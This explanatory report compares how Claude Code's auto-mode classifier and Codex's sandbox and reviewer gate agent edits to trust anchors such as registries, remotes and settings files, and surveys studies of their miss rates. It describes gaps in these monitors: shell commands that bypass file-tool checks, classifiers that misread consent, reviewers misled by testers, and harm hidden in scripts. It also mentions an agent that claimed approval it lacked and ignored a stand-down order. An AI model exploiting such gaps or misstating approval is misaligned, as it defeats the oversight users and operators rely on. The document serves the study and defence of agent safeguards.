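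## Which configuration changes Claude Code and Codex block or hold for approval

The agents in OpenAI's July tests ran without the checks built into the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. As of November 2026, Claude Code normally has a second AI model review an agent's attempt to change a trust anchor before the change is made. Codex relies more on the operating system, which blocks the agent from writing outside its project or using the network until someone approves.

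### How Claude Code reaches a decision

Claude Code has several permission modes. In Manual mode, the user approves most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a classifier (the second AI model) reviews actions instead. Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for individual and team subscriptions in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The bypassPermissions mode turns off nearly all checks, and Anthropic tells people to use it only in isolated environments such as containers.

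In auto mode, Claude Code goes through three steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt.
2. It approves actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

If several of the user's rules match a command, a rule that refuses it overrides one that prompts for approval, and both override one that allows it, even if the allowing rule is more specific. A developer's narrower rule therefore can't allow a command that the company forbids.

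When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends permission rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket access to the shell, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive command through without review, because the command may include a script or an option that the rule's author did not expect. One setting suspends all shell permissions, so that the classifier also reviews commands that narrow rules would have allowed. This gives more coverage but is slower.

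The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. The agent in the Cincinnati lab wrote "with your approval" just before it acted without approval. In Claude Code, the classifier would have received the command but not that sentence.

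When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

### Edits inside the project, and the protected paths

The second step lets most edits to a project through without review. Anthropic says that making every edit wait for the classifier would slow routine coding, and that people can review and undo these edits later through version control. Reviewing edits later is reasonable for source code, because somebody usually looks at the changes before the code is used. But the next command may read a settings file a few seconds after it is edited.

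Claude Code therefore keeps a list of protected paths, files and folders that the second step does not cover. Anthropic describes them as holding the state of the repository and Claude's own configuration, but the list also covers many other tools:

| What the settings affect | Examples of protected paths |
|---|---|
| Git | .git, .gitconfig, .gitmodules |
| The shell at startup | .bashrc, .zshrc, .profile |
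| Package managers | .npmrc, .yarnrc, bunfig.toml, .cargo |
| Editors and build tools | .vscode, .idea, .devcontainer, .bazelrc |
| Checks that run before a commit | .husky, .pre-commit-config.yaml |
| Claude Code | .claude, .claude.json, .mcp.json |

Several of the protected files and folders appeared in earlier cases. The Nx malware added its shutdown command to .bashrc and .zshrc, Elastic monitors .npmrc, and the worms of 2026 planted entries in .vscode and .claude. The list also includes Claude Code's stored copy of an organization's central settings. A few files that the agent needs to write during ordinary work, such as its plans and memory notes, are exempt.

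In auto mode, the classifier decides whether the agent may write to a protected path. A user's allow rule doesn't change this, because Claude Code checks for protected paths before it checks allow rules. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user. If the write is to Claude Code's own settings folder, the prompt can include an option to allow further edits until the session ends. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code approves writes to protected paths automatically only in bypassPermissions mode, or while planning in a session where that mode is available.

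Claude Code also checks where a write will end up, because a path with a harmless name can lead to a protected file through a symbolic link, which is a file or folder that points to another one. When that happens, Claude Code asks the user instead of leaving the decision to the classifier. It makes a similar check when a shell command sends its output to a file.

### Default blocks that concern trust anchors

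The classifier's default list has dozens of entries, many of them about deleting things or leaking data. Anthropic includes these blocks on changes to trust anchors and related safeguards:

- Pointing an API address, a proxy, a registry mirror or a webhook receiver (an address that gets automatic notifications) at an outside host that doesn't fit the task
- Installing packages from a public registry when the organization has an internal one
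- Changing DNS records or TLS certificates
- Changing where Git sends code, unless the user named the new destination
- Running a command with an option that turns off a safety check
- Reaching a public host through a resolver or proxy setting that the agent has rewritten to point outside

The first rule also covers example files. Developers often copy these files to create their real settings, so a wrong address in one can spread to everyone who copies it.

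Whether a host fits the task is a matter of judgment, because the address alone doesn't show who runs the server. The classifier can compare the edit with the user's request. The edit fits if the user asked for a switch to a mirror and gave its address, but a new registry address is much harder to explain if the user only wanted a failing test fixed.

The internal registry rule takes effect only once someone fills in the classifier's entry for the company's internal package registry or tells Claude in conversation that such a registry exists. The entry is part of a description of the company's servers that an administrator or user can write in ordinary prose, and Anthropic leaves it empty by default. The rule then covers an overeager agent that turns to the public registry because the company mirror lacks a package.

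Separate rules cover DNS records and resolver settings. A domain's owner publishes its DNS records, so editing them can affect everyone who visits the site, whereas a resolver setting affects only the computers that use it. Anthropic added the rule on rewritten resolvers and proxies in version 2.1.257, along with others that keep an agent within the machine or container it was given.

The classifier also blocks an agent from disabling a project's automated checks, removing tests that guard security behavior, or starting another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. It treats an agent's attempt to operate Claude Code's interface as an attempt to change the agent's own permissions.

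### What a user's instruction can override

A user can lift most of these blocks. Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into hard rules, which apply regardless of what the user wants, and soft rules, which written exceptions or an explicit instruction can override. The only default hard rule it names is the ban on data exfiltration.

The instruction has to be specific. Asking Claude to clean up a repository does not authorize a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Even "you can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. By the same standard, a request to get an installation working would not authorize moving the project to a different registry. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier blocks the next one unless the user has given standing permission.

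Users can also forbid an action in conversation, such as pushing code before they have looked at it, and the classifier blocks that action until they lift the ban. But the classifier checks the conversation for the instruction each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. Anthropic warns that this can remove the instruction, and recommends a written refusal rule for users who need a guarantee. The Cincinnati lab did not have such a rule to enforce its order to stand down.

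### Remotes as they stood when the session began

A remote is a copy of a repository on a server such as GitHub, where developers push their changes. Claude Code trusts the remotes configured when the session started, and an agent may normally push to them without an approval prompt. If the agent adds a remote or changes a remote's address during the session, Claude Code does not trust the new destination.

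A remote is trusted only if it was on the starting list. Otherwise, an agent could make any server trusted by adding it as a remote. The agent's later edits can't change the starting list, so it serves as a baseline, much like a Tripwire database on read-only media.

The rule is useful even when the agent has a good reason to change the repository's remotes. An agent might add a colleague's copy of the repository as a remote to compare two versions, which is harmless, and later push unfinished work there by mistake. The classifier can judge the push separately because adding the remote did not make it trusted.

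### Settings that a project cannot grant itself

Claude Code combines settings from several files. An organization's central settings take priority, and a project's file normally overrides the user's. If that order applied to every setting, a stranger's repository could switch off the checks on any agent that opened it. Anthropic therefore limits what a project's files can do, as pnpm does with placeholders.

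A project's settings file cannot start a Claude Code session in auto mode or bypassPermissions mode, although it could select bypassPermissions until version 2.1.257. It also cannot choose where Claude Code sends its activity logs, but it can set a few values that turn off log export.

A project also cannot write rules for the classifier. Anthropic explains that a repository, or a build step that writes to its folder, could otherwise add exceptions for itself. A project can still influence the classifier through its file of standing instructions, which both Claude and the classifier read. Anthropic suggests using that file for conventions such as never force-pushing.

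Other settings take effect only after the user trusts the folder, including rules that allow actions, access to additional folders, and most environment variables. Rules that deny actions or require a prompt apply immediately, because they can only restrict the agent. Anthropic's trust prompt lists the permissions and folder access that the project would grant, so the user can read them before accepting.

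Claude Code keeps a user's personal settings for a project in a separate local file and normally applies that file's permissions without waiting for the user to trust the project. But if Git tracks the file, it may have arrived with the repository, so Claude Code holds back its permissions until the user trusts the project, as it does for any other project settings file.

Codex has similar limits. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that even in a project the user has trusted, Codex ignores settings that would redirect credentials, change the model provider, or run notification or telemetry commands, and it prints a warning. These settings include the address of OpenAI's service, so a repository cannot use that setting to send the user's requests elsewhere. CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Claude Code, allowed that kind of redirection.

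### The sandbox around Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex as of June 2026. A sandbox determines what the agent's commands can do on the computer, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to ask for approval. With the usual settings, Codex doesn't need approval to read files, or to edit files and run commands in its workspace (the current folder plus the computer's temporary folders). It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network.

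The operating system enforces these limits. On a Mac, Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt, which runs a program under a list of permitted operations. On Linux, it uses one tool to restrict which files a program can reach and a filter to restrict which requests the program can make to the operating system. Windows has its own version of these controls.

Codex keeps three folders in the writable workspace read-only, along with everything inside them. The .git folder contains the project's history and its Git settings, including the addresses of its remotes, while .codex and .agents hold configuration for agents. If .git is a file that points to a Git folder somewhere else, Codex protects that folder too. A routine commit writes to .git, so OpenAI notes that it may need approval.

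Codex turns network access off by default, so a command that tries to download a package or contact a new proxy fails unless someone approves the access. A user who turns the network on can restrict it to certain domains, and a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it. Codex's cloud version can use the network to install a project's dependencies, but the agent then works offline by default. Before the agent starts, Codex removes any secrets that were needed for setup.

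When Codex filters traffic by domain name, it looks up the name before allowing the connection and blocks the connection if the address belongs to a private network. OpenAI acknowledges that this check reduces the risk without removing it, because the name can lead to a different address a moment later. It advises anyone worried about hostile DNS to restrict traffic at a lower level as well.

By default, requests to go beyond the sandbox go to the user for approval. An organization can send them instead to a reviewing agent, which checks for signs of data theft, attempts to find passwords, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. It refuses the most dangerous requests and approves other high-risk ones only with evidence that the user authorized them. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. The agent reviews only actions that already needed approval, so it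 does not check work inside the sandbox.

OpenAI (2026) described in May how its staff use Codex. Administrators allow only the read-only and ordinary workspace modes, and employees cannot override this restriction. A company network policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The policy covered employees' coding agents, but the training containers that used Artifactory were a separate system.

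### An enforced boundary and a judged rule

Claude Code's usual mode and Codex's usual sandbox handle many of the same changes in different ways:

| Attempted action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex in its default sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| Edit the agent's settings in the project | Classifier decides | Needs approval |
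| Change where Git sends code | Classifier blocks it unless the user named the destination | Needs approval |
| Edit a file outside the workspace | Classifier decides | Needs approval |
| Contact an outside server | Classifier decides, and normally allows requests that only read | Needs approval |

If .git is read-only, the operating system blocks any write to it, whether the write comes from a typed command or from a script that the command started. This stops a dangerous edit without the system having to recognize it as dangerous. But because the system checks only the location, it also blocks harmless changes to .git, and somebody then has to decide whether to allow the change.

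A classifier can consider the purpose of a change, so it can allow a new mirror that the user requested and block one that nobody mentioned. It can also be wrong, and in Anthropic's own tests it let some dangerous actions through. Anthropic writes that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety", and that it should not replace review of sensitive operations.

Written rules in Claude Code are a third kind of control. The program enforces them regardless of what the model does, but only by comparing text. Anthropic cautions that a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule that forbids access to a file covers Claude's file tools and common file commands, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends a sandbox when a restriction must apply to every process.

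Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands, which can be used with auto mode and blocks network access by default. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews the list along with the command, and an approval opens those hosts for that command only. Approval still depends on the classifier's judgment, but a mistaken approval has a limited effect.

A developer's personal exception can override a company's soft rule for the classifier, so Anthropic calls the combined rules "not a hard policy boundary". For actions that must never run, it advises administrators to add a rule blocking them to the central settings, which Claude Code applies before the classifier checks the action.

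### Thirteen experiments on three agents

In *Ring-0 by Default*, outside researchers Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested where such checks apply. The paper compares coding agents with operating systems, whose designers spent decades developing ways to separate programs from one another. The researchers ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all connected to the same OpenAI model, in containers without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the commands instead of the model, which showed whether the software would block an action whatever a model decided. In the others, the model chose its own actions, and they repeated each of those runs five times.

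They found that checks often cover only a single tool, not the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace even with permission checks bypassed, but a shell command could still write there. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after its file tool had refused. Trying a second tool after the first one fails is ordinary problem-solving and does not require malice.

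Network access had the same pattern. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but shell commands under all three agents could reach an internal host. When the model chose its own actions, it reached that host in five of five runs under Codex, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code, where it never tried. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions and tools each product gives the model, but did not test which mattered.

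All three agents could edit their own settings files when checks were bypassed, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that approves edits automatically. The experiment did not test whether the changes then took effect.

Much of this evidence comes from modes with the protections turned off, which Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against using outside an isolated environment. It therefore does not show that the same edits would succeed in normal use. In its default mode, Codex sandboxed both the shell and the file tool, and Claude Code asked for approval. The finding about single tools is still consistent with Anthropic's advice that a file rule does not cover every script.

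Li and colleagues also tested how the two products handle five kinds of bad reply from their reviewing models (Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer), including garbled text, an error message and no answer. Both products blocked the action in every case, though only after one to three minutes of retries. This matches the vendors' documentation.

Li and colleagues are less satisfied with what the reviewing models read. Both receive the text of the action, which the agent wrote, and Codex's reviewer also receives tool output and the agent's justification. Li and colleagues did not try to mislead either reviewer, so their concern rests on argument rather than a measured failure. They apply three criteria from a 1972 study by James Anderson: a check must cover every access, the program it governs must be unable to alter it, and people must be able to verify that it is correct. They judge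 that a sandbox on the host computer meets all three, a monitor that depends on a model can meet the third only in part, and instructions in a prompt meet none.

In all 45 runs of another experiment, a helper agent could write outside the workspace exactly when the agent that started it could, so delegating a task did not reduce the agent's authority. The experiment did not cover Claude Code's auto mode, in which the classifier reviews a helper's task before the helper starts, each of its actions, and its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the helper's report with a security warning.

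## How often human and model reviewers catch dangerous actions

An approval prompt protects a computer only if the reviewer recognizes a bad action. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In other tests from 2026, the classifier's miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81%, depending mostly on which actions the tests included.

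### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it, because the vendor had changed only the prompt's text.

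The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Both therefore blocked 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

The testers also became less careful as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could have another cause, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared.

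With 1,053 testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the study may not resemble ordinary work. The project was artificial and the testers had nothing at stake, so they may have assumed that no command could do damage. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. It gives no figures from the study for harmless commands, which matter because a reviewer who blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

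Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

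### Approval fatigue

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. The high approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because most prompts are for harmless actions and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is better evidence of fatigue, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

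Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example because it named a setup script without showing what the script would do.

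Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. This second difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

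These are people's descriptions of their own habits, and a quick approval can have several causes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and not necessarily from growing trust in the agent. A product that learned from past approvals could therefore count an approval given out of fatigue as consent.

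### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic published the first error rates for the classifier in March 2026, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. Its second stage reasons at more length about anything the first stage flagged.

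| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% false positives |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% false negatives | 17% false negatives |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% false negatives | 5.7% false negatives |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the 52 actions came from real work. But the sample is small, and the classifier missed about nine of them. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the same method gives a much narrower range of 4.4% to 7.3%.

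The interval accounts only for chance variation, and how Anthropic gathered the 52 actions may matter more. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out any action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

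Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, but the August study suggests that few people do. The March figures are for an older version of the classifier. Anthropic had changed it by August, and since the fall the company's *Permission modes* page has listed Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier's usual model.

### Five harmful actions in 10,000

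A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and that five of them are harmful. The five is an assumption chosen for illustration. At the March error rates, the classifier would sort the actions roughly like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4 | 40 |
| Allowed | 1 | 9,955 |

Only about one block in eleven would stop real harm. The first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms. The second stage would remove about 810 of them, but on average it would also let through about half a harmful action that the first stage had flagged. A person who caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, would on average stop fewer than one of the five.

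Forty false alarms are tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually just makes another attempt after a block, without interrupting anyone. If all 44 blocks went to a person, that person would see ten false alarms for each real one and might start approving actions by habit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that sends five, because the routine actions use up the attention needed to catch a dangerous one.

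### What the classifier sees

Anthropic withholds from the classifier both the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, such as the contents of a file or web page. An attacker can plant instructions in those results, and withholding them prevents the classifier from following those instructions. A separate program scans the results for such instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

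Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't see results, it often cannot identify what an action affects. If an agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

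### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, an AI safety company that also sells a monitor for coding agents, tested auto mode for two weeks with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response and reported that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

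Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic reviewer. An average of only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks bypassed and no classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

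### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI published its own figures for the Codex reviewer in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox permitted 9,280, so the reviewer never saw them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

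The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior and missed 9.7%. OpenAI does not give the number of cases. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real actions and OpenAI's from invented ones, so comparing them does not show which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

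### Independent tests with incomplete instructions

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Agents made 36.8% of their changes by editing project files, which auto mode's classifier does not normally review. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

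In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on the same tasks. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that its agent attempted. Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84, and the checker in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, approved 28 of 35.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 were wrong only because they broke a rule that nobody had stated. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say so. A careful human colleague could not have known this rule either, though they might have asked first. The miss rates therefore partly measure how incomplete the instructions were.

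Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the products judge the recorded actions again:

| Product | Bad actions missed, original request | Bad actions missed, limits stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
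| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas adjusting a classifier's strictness normally reduces one and increases the other. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, and real users would leave some limits out.

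With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

These findings also bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the checker. In tests of nine models under a common procedure, adding tool results did not reduce misses with the original requests, but it cut them from 9% to 2% once the requests stated the agent's limits. A checker that sees only a job number can make little use of a rule about whose jobs the agent may cancel.

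Small samples are a problem here too. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Any error rate also depends partly on who labeled the actions, because people don't fully agree on which ones are risky. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

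### Harm hidden in a script

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different weakness, that a reviewer may see a command but not the code it runs. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then shows a reviewing model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state.

In tests by Caper's developers, 62.7% of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool ended in damage under Claude Code's auto mode, compared with 7.8% under Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. On a broader set of tasks, the harm rate was 19.7% with no reviewer, 14.8% under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper. The developers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's usual classifier, so the figures do not describe Claude Code as most people use it.

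### No error rate for configuration changes

None of these studies gives an error rate for changes to registries, proxies, resolvers, certificate stores or search paths. The August study does not sort its dangerous commands by type. Ji and Yang's tasks involve jobs, services, stored files and code branches. OpenAI's *Auto-review* page lists "broad or persistent security weakening" among the actions its reviewer should block, but the published 90.3% combines security weakening with data transfers and irreversible operations.

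The category in the Caper study closest to changing trust settings is persistence, which includes scheduled jobs that keep running later. Harm occurred in nine of the 54 persistence tasks (16.7%) under auto mode and eleven (20.4%) with no reviewer, a difference of only two tasks. In sixteen of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, the tool deleted or blanked a configuration file but did not redirect anything, and the researchers do not report those tasks separately.

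Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, including changes to deployment, infrastructure and production configuration. Depending on the type, 21% to 36% of developers often approved the action without close review. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve such changes carelessly.

The testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, and people would probably catch even fewer changes to a registry address, because the new address looks much like the old one. For the classifier, the difficulty is again consent. Yang's results suggest that a company would gain a lot by naming its internal registry when it describes its servers to the classifier.

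In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as having little authorization, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. This weakness could matter for settings changes. A one-line registry edit also seems small and reversible, but packages installed before it is reverted are harder to undo.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when someone later runs or publishes it. Waiting reduces false alarms, but with a registry setting the later event is an ordinary install command. Caper has a similar gap because it observes shell commands but leaves direct file edits to the agent's own product. These tests all concern approval before an action, so they do not measure how often a reviewer who inspects the computer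 afterward finds a changed setting. The oversight agent in Cincinnati failed to find one.
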